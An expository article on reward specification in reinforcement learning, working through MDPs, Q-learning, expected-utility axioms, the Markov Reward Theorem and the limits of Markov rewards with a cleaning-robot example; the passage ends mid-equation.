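# Reward specification and the fixed-goal assumption in reinforcement learning

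## What does the designer supply, and what does the agent learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Unlike a program in supervised learning, which learns from labelled examples, the agent isn't shown the right action. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play backgammon and Go, control robots and energy storage, and, more recently, train language models.

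Reward specification means writing the rule that assigns numerical rewards to events. In a standard problem, a designer does this before the agent takes its first step. The designer also supplies a few other things and leaves the agent to learn the rest. This division matters because learning can correct mistakes only in the part left to the agent.

### A floor, a robot and the parts of an MDP

The usual formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). A very small example has all the parts. A robot looks after a single floor, and the two states are "dirty" and "clean". On a dirty floor, the robot's only action is "clean", which works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the floor dirty. On a clean floor, it can "rest", which keeps the floor clean, or "spill", which makes it dirty. The designer wants a clean floor, so the true reward (the reward function that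 expresses what the designer wants) is 1 for each step that ends with a clean floor and 0 for any other step.

| Floor now | Action | Floor next | Probability | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dirty | "clean" | clean | 0.8 | 1 |
| dirty | "clean" | dirty | 0.2 | 0 |
| clean | "rest" | clean | 1 | 1 |
| clean | "spill" | dirty | 1 | 0 |

The list of actions includes "spill" because a robot that can carry a bucket can also tip it over. The list covers what the agent can do, whether or not anybody wants it done.

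The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The remaining part, the discount factor γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With the robot's discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the next step, 0.9 one step later, and 0.81 one step after that. The textbook section *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem* says a discount of 0.9 can mean either that the agent prefers early rewards to late ones or that the game has a 0.1 chance of ending at every step.

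The discount is part of the goal, because changing it can change what the agent should do even when the world stays the same. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 one step later. At a discount of 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.8, so the agent should wait. At 0.4, it is worth only 0.8, so the agent should take the immediate reward.

"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The designer must therefore define the states in enough detail for this to hold. If stains became harder to remove with age, "dirty" would be too coarse, and the list of states would need entries such as "dirty since today" and "dirty for a week". An MDP also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as a simplification of a more general problem,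 in which the agent receives only partial observations and must keep its own running summary of the situation.

### From rewards to values

A policy, usually written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The same policy can produce different returns by chance, so the value function V(s) gives the expected, or average, return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there on. Murphy describes the agent's aim, to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, as maximum expected utility, a term from decision theory.

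Nobody has to add up an infinite stream to find a value. The value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here a is the action that the policy picks in state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The best possible policy picks whichever action makes the right-hand side largest. This is well defined because there is one equation and one unknown for each state, although Watkins and Dayan (1992) concede in *Q-Learning* that it might look circular, since values appear on both sides.

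For the robot there are two. Take the policy of always resting on a clean floor. The robot earns 1 and is then back exactly where it started, so

V(clean) = 1 + 0.9 × V(clean), which gives V(clean) = 10.

The second reading of the discount leads to the same figure. If the game has a 0.1 chance of ending at every step, it lasts ten steps on average, and the robot earns 1 on each. From a dirty floor, the attempt to clean either succeeds, which brings a reward of 1 and a state worth 10, or fails, which brings nothing and another try:

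V(dirty) = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × V(dirty)) = 8 + 0.18 × V(dirty)

So V(dirty) = 8/0.82, or about 9.76. This is only 0.24 less than the value of a clean floor, because the robot usually cleans the floor on the first attempt and loses reward only when an attempt fails.

We can check whether resting is the best policy by letting the robot spill once and behave well afterwards. The spill earns 0 and leaves the floor dirty, so it is worth 0.9 × 9.76 = 8.78, compared with 10 for resting. If the robot spills at every opportunity, the values are much lower: the Bellman equation gives 4.65 for the dirty floor and 4.19 for the clean one. The clean floor is now worth less than the dirty one because the robot's next action there is to spill.

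A single spill lowers immediate reward by 1 but lowers value by 1.22, because the robot may need several attempts to clean up. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in the list of practical pitfalls for the chapter on basic learning methods. The designer's rule determines the reward, while value also depends on the discount, the policy and how the world behaves, and has to be worked out.

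### Known lists, unknown effects

All of that arithmetic used the figure 0.8, a fact about the environment that a learning agent normally lacks. The designer may not know it either, and Murphy notes that the environment's probabilities are "usually unknown". The agent does have the lists of states and actions. *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem* gives the agent in its first example six states, labelled s0 to s5, and four actions, and adds, "That is all the agent knows before it starts." The agent has to discover how the states connect, what the actions do and where the rewards lie.

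The textbook's second example illustrates the point better. It is a game on a grid of 25 squares, with monsters that damage the agent, prizes that appear in the corners and a station that repairs damage. Each state combines the agent's square, whether the agent is damaged, and one of five possibilities for the prize, which makes 250 states. The agent knows that there are 250 states and four actions, and at each step it sees which state it is in and what reward it got. It has no concept of damage. Visiting the repair station earns no reward, so the agent has to discover by trial and error that some states are worse than others and that visiting this square leads out of them.

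So a "known domain" here is one whose states and actions are all known, even if its dynamics are not. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) likewise describes the decision maker in an ordinary MDP as knowing all the states and actions, and earlier work on learning as finding out what the actions do.

The assumption can be relaxed for states. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, observes that even where one could in principle enumerate the states, the agent does not know them all in advance and encounters them as it goes. Halpern and colleagues agree that this causes no major problem so long as the agent knows its actions. A program that keeps a table of states can add a row when it encounters a new one. A missing action is more serious because the agent will never try it.

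The reward needs more care, because in one sense the agent has to learn that too. In the textbook's version nobody hands the agent the reward function. It sees one number after each action and has to infer the pattern. But what it infers is what the rule pays. Whether the rule pays for the right things is a different question, and the stream of numbers contains no evidence on it. If the designer had typed 1 for a dirty floor and 0 for a clean one, the robot would have learned that pattern just as accurately and spilled whenever it could. (Authors differ on where to draw the reward in their diagrams. Some put its computation in the environment, while Murphy has one in which the agent computes it internally from a goal. Neither placement tells anyone whether the rule is right.)

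*MLREF* (2026), a paper on designing rewards with the help of language models, says that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned". This is fair if the algorithm, environment and discount are fixed, because the reward is then the only channel through which the agent receives its task. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. In the paper's own notation, the learned policy also depends on the algorithm and the environment, and the discount matters too, as the choice between 1 now and 2 later shows.

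### Learning the values by trial

A robot that isn't told the 0.8 probability that cleaning succeeds can still work out that a dirty floor has a value of 9.76. One way is to estimate the probability from its own attempts and then solve the Bellman equation. If 40 of 50 attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.8 and the value is correct. Early estimates can be poor. After two successes in five attempts, the robot would put the probability at 0.4 and the value at 8.70.

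The other route skips the estimate altogether. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in a 1989 doctoral thesis, works with a table that has one entry, Q(s, a), for each state and each action available there. The entry is the agent's current guess at the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the agent updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (best entry for the next state) ]

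The learning rate α sets how far the guess moves, and r is the reward just received. Suppose the robot's table has the correct value of 10 for resting on a clean floor and a guess of 9 for cleaning a dirty one, with α at 0.1. If the robot cleans successfully, the bracket is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the new entry is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1. If the attempt fails, the bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the entry falls to 8.91.

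Successes come four times as often as failures, so the entry climbs on average until it reaches 9.76. There, a success would raise it by 0.024 and a failure would lower it by 0.098, four times as much, so the two cancel over time. The 0.8 affects the entry through how often each kind of update happens, and is not itself stored in the table.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the learning rates shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on). A constant rate of 0.1 doesn't meet this condition, and the robot's entry would keep fluctuating around 9.76 indefinitely. The proof applies only to values stored in a lookup table. Watkins had already shown that other ways of storing them may not converge correctly, which matters for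 problems too large for a table.

The most demanding condition is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Suppose all entries start at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot always takes the action with the highest entry. It cleans the dirty floor, and that entry rises to 0.5. On the clean floor, "rest" and "spill" are tied at 0, and the robot happens to pick "spill". The new entry is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, which is higher than 0, so the robot now spills whenever the floor is clean. Its entries drift towards the poor values of the always-spill policy, 4.65 and 4.19. The entry for resting should be 10, but it stays at 0 because the robot never tries resting, even though the reward was right and the lists were complete. Practical versions therefore force some random choices. Watkins and Dayan admit that requiring infinitely many tries is a strong condition, but argue that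 no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

Their proof also explains why the method works without a model of the world. They imagine writing each step of experience on a card, with the state, action, reward and next state, and stacking the cards in order. From this deck they build an artificial decision process that replays old steps, working down from recent cards to earlier ones. The Q-table always contains exactly the optimal values for this artificial process. As the deck grows, the transition probabilities and average rewards of the artificial process approach those of the real one, so its optimal values approach the real ones. The table therefore comes to reflect the real dynamics without the agent ever recording them explicitly.

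With enough trials, the robot can correct a bad guess about its mop or a bad entry in its table, but no number of trials will let it change the reward column or add an entry for an action that isn't on the list. The fixed-goal assumption is that one reward function, set before learning starts, is the right standard throughout. The known-domain assumption is that the lists of possible states and actions are complete before learning starts, though the agent may still have to learn what the actions do.

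## Is a value function an expected utility?

Murphy describes the agent's aim as maximum expected utility, which implies that the value of a state is an expected utility. This is true if utilities are assigned to whole histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some time. Confusion usually comes from assigning them to something smaller, such as the last state or a single step. The utilities are also defined by whatever reward the designer wrote, so calling a value an expected utility doesn't imply that the designer wrote the right reward.

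### From one choice to many

Decision theory starts with a single choice. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, give the example of a farmer who picks a grain and a fertiliser, waits for the harvest and receives a payoff that depends on the crop. Leaving out what the farmer observes beforehand, their formula is

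EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × R(s)

where the sum runs over the possible final states s. With one action and one final state, reward and utility are the same thing. If the cleaning robot had a single attempt at a dirty floor and everything stopped there, the attempt would have an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

But the robot carries on, so the final state no longer determines how well things went. Over five steps, it might clean the floor on the first attempt and rest for the other four, or fail four times and succeed on the last. Both histories end with a clean floor, so a utility that depends only on the final state would rate them equal. The discounted rewards, however, add up to 4.10 for the early success and 0.66 for the late one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, illustrate this distinction by comparing chess, where only the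 final result matters, with gymnastics, where the whole performance does.

So the sum has to run over histories h:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × u(h)

The policy π affects only the probabilities. A given history has the same utility whichever policy produced it.

For the robot, u(h) is the return. If the floor starts dirty and the robot's policy is to clean when the floor is dirty and rest when it is clean, then k, the attempt on which it succeeds, determines the whole history. The probability of k − 1 failures followed by a success is 0.8 × 0.2^(k−1). The robot receives no reward for the failures and a reward of 1 at every step from the success onwards. The discounted value of those rewards is 10 at the moment of success and 10 × 0.9^(k−1) at the start.

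| Successful attempt k | Probability | Utility of the history | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 9 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 8.1 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.0064 | 7.29 | 0.047 |
| 5 or more | 0.0016 | at most 6.56 | 0.010 |

Each product is 0.18 times the one before, so the full sum is 8/(1 − 0.18) = 9.76, the same value that the Bellman equation gave. The top row covers success at the first attempt and contributes 8. The remaining rows are a copy of the whole table with every probability multiplied by 0.2 and every utility by 0.9, so together they contribute 0.18 × V(dirty). These are the two terms of the Bellman equation for the dirty floor, which gives the expected utility of infinitely many histories by grouping them according to their first step.

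This task involves four different quantities. A final-state utility would give 1 to any history that ends with a clean floor. The utility of a history is its return, for instance 9 when the robot succeeds on the second attempt and then rests. The reward is the 1 the robot earns for a single step that ends with the floor clean. The value, 9.76, is the expected return from the dirty floor under a given policy.

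A designer who confuses reward with value while writing the reward can do serious damage. The mistake happens to be harmless for the robot, because resting would still be best if the designer gave a reward of 10 for reaching a clean floor and 9.76 for a dirty one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a three-state example where the mistake is ruinous. An agent waits in a common state, with reward 0, until it gets a rare chance to move on. It then passes through a middle state, with reward −1, and reaches a goal with reward M before returning to the common state. If M is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, a full round earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step.

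The middle state has a high value because the goal is one step away. If the designer therefore gives it a reward of M/20, here 5, the agent does best by staying there and collecting 5 at every step. Under the true reward, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value, however slight, has this effect once M is large enough and the chance of moving on is small enough.

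### Four axioms about gambles

So far the utilities have come from the reward, but decision theorists usually derive them from preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, saying that one outcome has a higher utility than another just means that the person prefers it. The preferences must also cover gambles, because a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine what to do under uncertainty.

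The encyclopedia's example is a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain. Staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry while carrying one has a utility of 5, and getting wet has a utility of 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, and the walker's choices between gambles reveal those gaps.

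In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used four axioms to work out when expected utility can represent a person's preferences between gambles. Three histories that a designer might compare will illustrate the axioms: in "early" the floor is clean from the first step on, in "late" it is clean from the third step on, and in "never" it is never clean.

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good. A designer who has no view at all on whether a clean but scratched floor is better than, worse than or just as good as a dirty intact one breaks this axiom.
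- Transitivity: a designer who prefers early to late, and late to never, also prefers early to never.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Suppose there is some chance of a power cut that leaves the floor dirty for good. A designer who prefers early to late must still prefer a plan that gives early if the power holds to one that gives late if the power holds, whatever the chance of a cut.
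- Continuity: there is a break-even chance p at which the designer is indifferent between getting late for certain and a gamble that gives early with probability p and never otherwise.

People have found independence the hardest axiom to accept. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) recall in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that it made people sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's early results. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. In the power-cut case, the choice of plan makes no difference if the power has failed, and early is better if it has held, so the designer has no reason to switch either way.

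The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that preferences meet these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles in the same order. The usual proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1, the worst 0, and anything in between its break-even chance. With the robot's reward and discount, early has a utility of 10, late 8.1 and never 0, so the break-even chance for late is 0.81. Somebody who had never seen the reward function could recover these utilities, up to the choice of scale, by asking the designer about gambles.

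The scale is arbitrary because the utilities of the best and worst outcomes were free choices. Utility is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Abel and Ho (2026) say in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing except through the preferences it helps to represent.

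### A reward for every utility

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that classical expected utility theory typically deals with final outcomes. The theory doesn't assign utilities to individual steps, but it can still cover sequences if each complete history counts as one outcome. The theorem then gives every history a utility, but these utilities needn't follow any pattern, so two histories that differ in one step could have very different utilities.

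Even so, a reward is easy to extract. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. When we add up the rewards along a history, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the last utility minus the first. So every utility over histories is a sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. If the reward can depend on the whole history, this follows almost trivially from the four axioms.

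But such a reward may be useless in practice. Suppose the designer cares only whether the floor has been clean at least once, and gives a history a utility of 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. The step from dirty to clean then earns 1 the first time and 0 after every later spill, so nobody can work out the reward from that step alone. For more complicated preferences, computing the reward might require remembering everything that has happened, which Bowling and colleagues note may be beyond any bounded agent or observer.

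The robot's ordinary discounted return has this problem in a mild form. A clean third step adds 0.81 to the utility of the history, and a clean fourth step adds 0.729, so the amount added depends on the date. Building histories from the front avoids this. When a step t is added before a history h, the return of the longer history is the reward for t plus 0.9 times the return of h, whatever the date. The remaining question is which preferences allow this construction.

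### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues answer with a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Informally, putting the same step in front of two options shrinks the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Write t·A for step t followed by gamble A. In terms of utility, the condition is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [ u(A) − u(B) ]

An axiom about preferences can't assume utilities, though, so they restate it as indifference between two gambles. Moving the minus terms to the other side gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). Dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns the coefficients into probabilities. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two gambles:

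- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

In the robot example, let t be a failed attempt, A a successful one and B another failure, with nothing after A or B. At a discount of 0.9, the two probabilities are 0.526 and 0.474. The gamble between t·A and B has an expected utility of 0.526 × 0.9 + 0.474 × 0, and the gamble between t·B and A has 0.526 × 0 + 0.474 × 1. Both equal 0.474. If γ(t) is 1, the gambles are 50/50, and the designer doesn't mind which of the two options the extra step delays.

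Their Markov Reward Theorem says that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if some utility function represents them and has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

with the empty history worth 0. The reward r(t) now depends only on the step itself, which makes it a Markov reward. Applying the equation to its own right-hand side again and again gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on, which is the return with a discount that can vary from step to step.

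The proof is short. The four older axioms supply a utility function, and adding a constant sets the empty history to 0. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with the history h as A and the empty history as B. The gamble between t·h and nothing must have the same utility as the gamble between t alone and h, so

u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

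The other direction follows from the formula, which makes u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equal to r(t) for every A. The expression therefore has the same value for A and B, and setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Doubling every reward leaves the designer's preferences unchanged, but adding a constant can change them. This is because the theorem covers histories of different lengths, including the empty one, and a constant bonus favours the longer ones. Adding 1 to every reward gives a failed attempt a utility of 1, so the designer would now seem to prefer failing to doing nothing. In the robot's endless task, the same addition doesn't affect preferences because it raises every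 return by 10.

The theorem deals only with finite histories, so endless tasks need a further convention. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, for every history length from some point onwards, the designer weakly prefers the first policy's gamble over histories to the second's. They describe this as one simple option among several.

They also allow the preferences to belong to the designer instead of the agent. The histories then consist of what the designer observes, which may include things the agent cannot see. For example, the designer's camera might show stains that the robot's sensor misses. The robot would then receive a reward based on those stains but could not compute that reward itself.

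### The discount as a claim about preferences

In the theorem, the designer's preferences determine both the reward and the discount. Choosing a discount of 0.9 for the robot means treating a floor that is certain to be clean from the second step on as exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.9 chance of a floor that is clean from the first step on and a 0.1 chance of one that is never clean. If the designer prefers one of these options to the other, the discount is wrong, even if every reward is right.

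Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers both the reward and the discount from a designer's answers about gambles. It finds the utility of each step done once and done twice, then computes the discount as γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For example, if one rest on a clean floor is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, the discount is 0.9. The formula fails for a step that earns 0, such as a failed attempt. The designer would then have to compare taking some other step immediately with taking it after the failed attempt. The number of comparisons depends on the number of different steps, not on the much larger number of histories.

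The discount can instead be read as the chance that the task will end, which is a fact about the world. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh read it this way, leaving the discount out of their definition of an MDP and putting it into the probability of termination. The choice of reading matters when the facts change. Somebody who discounts only because they believe the robot has a 0.1 chance of breaking down at each step should revise the discount if they learn that the robot is sturdier, but somebody who discounts only because they prefer clean floors sooner has no reason to.

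The five axioms allow the discount to vary from step to step. A constant discount requires the stronger condition that one number works for all steps, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) both state as a separate version of the axiom. This condition can fail when steps take different amounts of time. If cleaning takes two minutes and resting takes one, a designer who discounts by 0.9 a minute should discount by 0.81 after a cleaning step and 0.9 after a rest.

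Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the standard constant discount leaves out preferences that one might well call rational. In the paper's main example an agent walks along a cliff for ever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
| --- | --- |
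| stay on the low path for ever | 100 |
| stay on the middle path for ever | 0 |
| stay on the high path for ever | 50 |
| from the middle, jump down at once | 80 |
| from the middle, wait one step and then jump | 70 |
| from the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| from the high path, wait one step and then jump twice | 60 |

Waiting one step on the middle path turns a plan worth 80 into one worth 70, so with a constant discount of 0.9 the reward for the wait must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. On the high path it must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying forever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path. Both the values and their order are wrong, since staying on the high path should be worth 50 more. No other constant discount corrects the order, because the reward for waiting on the middle path exceeds the one on the high path by 10 × (1 − γ), which is positive for every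 γ below 1.

The conflict disappears if the discount can vary. Pitis uses a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for staying high, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 for staying in the middle, and a discount of 0.9 for the other moves. These values reproduce all seven utilities. The general result assumes seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and three are about planning: actions that could never come up make no difference, preferences between plans stay the same before and after the agent acts, and what happens in the very distant future matters less and less. Together, the seven axioms give an equation like Bellman's in which both the reward and the discount depend on the state and action.

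Pitis allows a discount above 1, while Bowling and colleagues stop at 1. The usual objection is that an agent that repeated such a step forever would accumulate unlimited utility. Pitis replies that endless repetition may have zero probability. For example, if an agent trying to stay on the high path slips off half the time, the attempt has a finite utility of 182.5 even with a discount of 1.2.

How much this matters depends on what the designer uses the numbers for. Pitis stipulates the cliff utilities and offers no evidence that anyone has such preferences. Pitis also proves that for any constant discount below 1, exactly one reward function keeps the best policy optimal and gives the right values for following it and for departing from it once. On the cliff, the rewards of −2 and −3 belong to that function, and an agent that maximises it correctly jumps down immediately, which is the right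 choice. The errors affect comparisons between worse policies. An agent that never finds the best policy has to rely on those comparisons, and Pitis thinks that in complex tasks every agent may be in this position.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach similar formulas by adding one axiom at a time. Under their memorylessness axiom, a shared past doesn't affect the comparison of two futures. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows, and the multiplier may exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that this axiom is equivalent to their own fifth axiom without the upper limit on γ. Additivity is stricter because it requires that the designer can judge each part of a history separately and add up the results. Path-obliviousness is stricter still, since it allows only the start and end states to count.

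| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h |
| --- | --- |
| none | any number |
| memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) any positive number |
| temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| temporal γ-indifference with one γ for all steps | r(t) + γu(h) |
| additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state), where φ gives each state a number |

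The last row is the final-state utility from the chess example, written as a reward. If φ is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, cleaning earns 1, spilling loses 1 and resting earns nothing. A robot that spent all day spilling and cleaning up, and finished with a clean floor, would earn the same total reward as one that left a clean floor alone.

### What the axioms cannot check

The value of a state is an expected utility for anyone whose preferences the reward and discount represent. It is the designer's expected utility only if the designer's preferences meet the five axioms of the Markov Reward Theorem, which rule out some goals, and the reward in the program represents those preferences. The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists for any preferences that meet the axioms, but the designer may still have programmed a different one.

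The axioms also can't help catch a mistake, because the converse of the theorem also holds. Any assignment of rewards to steps, with discounts between 0 and 1, defines preferences that meet all five axioms. The mistyped reward, which is 1 for a dirty floor and 0 for a clean one, therefore gives valid expected utilities for someone who wants a dirty floor. Under this reward, spilling at every opportunity has a value of 5.35 from a dirty floor and 5.81 from a clean one, while cleaning and resting has values of only 0.24 and 0.

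## Which goals can be written as a reward?

The five axioms rule out some goals, and researchers disagree about whether that is a loss. The disagreement goes back to Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

People sometimes confuse the 2004 claim with a bolder one from 2021. In *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill. Either claim could be true without the other. It might be possible to write every goal as a reward even if maximising reward never taught an agent to talk, and maximising reward might produce a very capable agent even if some human goals can't be written as rewards.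 The 2004 claim is the relevant one for somebody who has to specify a reward.

### Alice, Bob and the task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, turned the hypothesis into a mathematical question with two characters. Alice has a task, and Bob is a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice knows the environment completely, including the transition probabilities, the starting state and the discount, but she can choose only the reward, which must be Markov. She succeeds if the values of Bob's policies, measured from the starting state, are in the order her task requires.

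Her task can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, all of them must tie for the highest value. In a looser version, they may differ so long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
- A partial ranking of policies. Alice might call some policies great and some terrible, and have no view on the rest.
- A partial ranking of courses of events of a fixed length. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point within twenty.

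Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which pick one fixed action in each state, and they ignore how quickly Bob would learn. They prove that for each form of task there is some environment, and some task in it, for which no Markov reward works. Abel and Ho later restate this as a result about every finite environment. That is too strong, because the cleaning robot's floor allows only two policies, resting and spilling, and Alice can make either one best or make them tie by setting every reward to 0.

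### The robot that would have cleaned

The first of their two counterexamples, which Bowling and colleagues call the steady-state type, is easy to reproduce by giving the robot a second action on a dirty floor, "wait", which leaves the floor dirty. The floor starts clean. Alice accepts only the diligent policy, which rests on a clean floor and cleans a dirty one. She rejects the lazy policy, which also rests on a clean floor but waits on a dirty one.

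If the floor starts clean, both robots rest forever. They take the same steps and collect the same rewards, so no reward function can give the diligent policy a higher value.

Bowling and colleagues reply that the task violates an assumption they make before stating any axioms. They assume that a designer prefers one policy to another only because of the histories the policies produce, and these two policies produce the same history. (Pitis has an axiom to the same effect.) They also object to defining a goal as a policy, because an agent with such a goal has nothing to work out and only has to carry out the policy.

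This reply seems mostly right, although designers do care what a robot would do on a dirty floor, usually because the floor might get dirty. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance at each step that somebody spills something while the robot rests. With the original reward and discount, the diligent policy is then worth 9.88 from a clean floor and the lazy one 9.08, which removes the difficulty.

Some goals are about what is possible, such as the requirement that a robot should always be able to get back to its charger, whether or not it ever goes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) calls these tasks "modal" and derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express them. It does the same for multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks. Abel and colleagues had offered only counterexamples. If Alice knows the environment, she can work out which states cut the robot off from its charger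 and penalise those.

### Soap in the morning, vinegar in the evening

In the second counterexample, the entailment type, the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another. Suppose the robot washes the floor every morning and every evening, with either soap or vinegar. Alice wants it to use both each day, in either order. The only states are "morning" and "evening", and each leads to the other whatever the robot uses.

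Of the four policies, two are acceptable (soap then vinegar, vinegar then soap) and two are not (soap twice, vinegar twice). Each policy's value is a weighted sum of one morning reward and one evening reward. The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the weighted sum of all four possible rewards, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. Because these totals are equal, the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones.

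Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or how actions lead from state to state doesn't help. They also give a more natural case, in which an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction but can choose any direction. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward expresses this goal.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom, under which putting the same step before two options can shrink the gap between them but can't reverse it. Alice prefers vinegar in the evening after a morning with soap, but soap after a morning with vinegar. Under the axiom, the first preference requires vinegar to have higher utility than soap in the evening, and the second requires the opposite.

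One remedy is to enlarge the state. Alice can split "evening" into "evening after soap" and "evening after vinegar" and give a reward of 1 whenever the robot switches. Or she can leave the robot's states alone, keep her own record of what it used, and compute the reward from that. This works here because the robot can use soap every morning and vinegar every evening without remembering what it used last.

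Abel and colleagues are wary of history-based rewards in general, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length and the state may have to grow too. But Alice's reward needs only one fact from the history, which product the robot used last. Her original states were too coarse to capture what she cared about, just as "dirty" would be too coarse if old stains were harder to remove.

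### Finding a reward, or proving that none exists

Alice may not be able to guess a suitable reward even when one exists, so Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding one. It relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards. The weight on the reward for an action in a given state is the average number of times the policy takes that action there, with later times discounted. Alice knows the environment, so she can calculate the weights before choosing any rewards.

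Take the robot's original floor, starting dirty. A robot that rests whenever the floor is clean has a weight of 1.22 on cleaning and 8.78 on resting. A robot that spills has 5.81 on cleaning and 4.19 on spilling. Write c, r and s for the rewards for cleaning, resting and spilling. If Alice wants the robot to rest, she needs

1.22c + 8.78r ≥ 5.81c + 4.19s + ε

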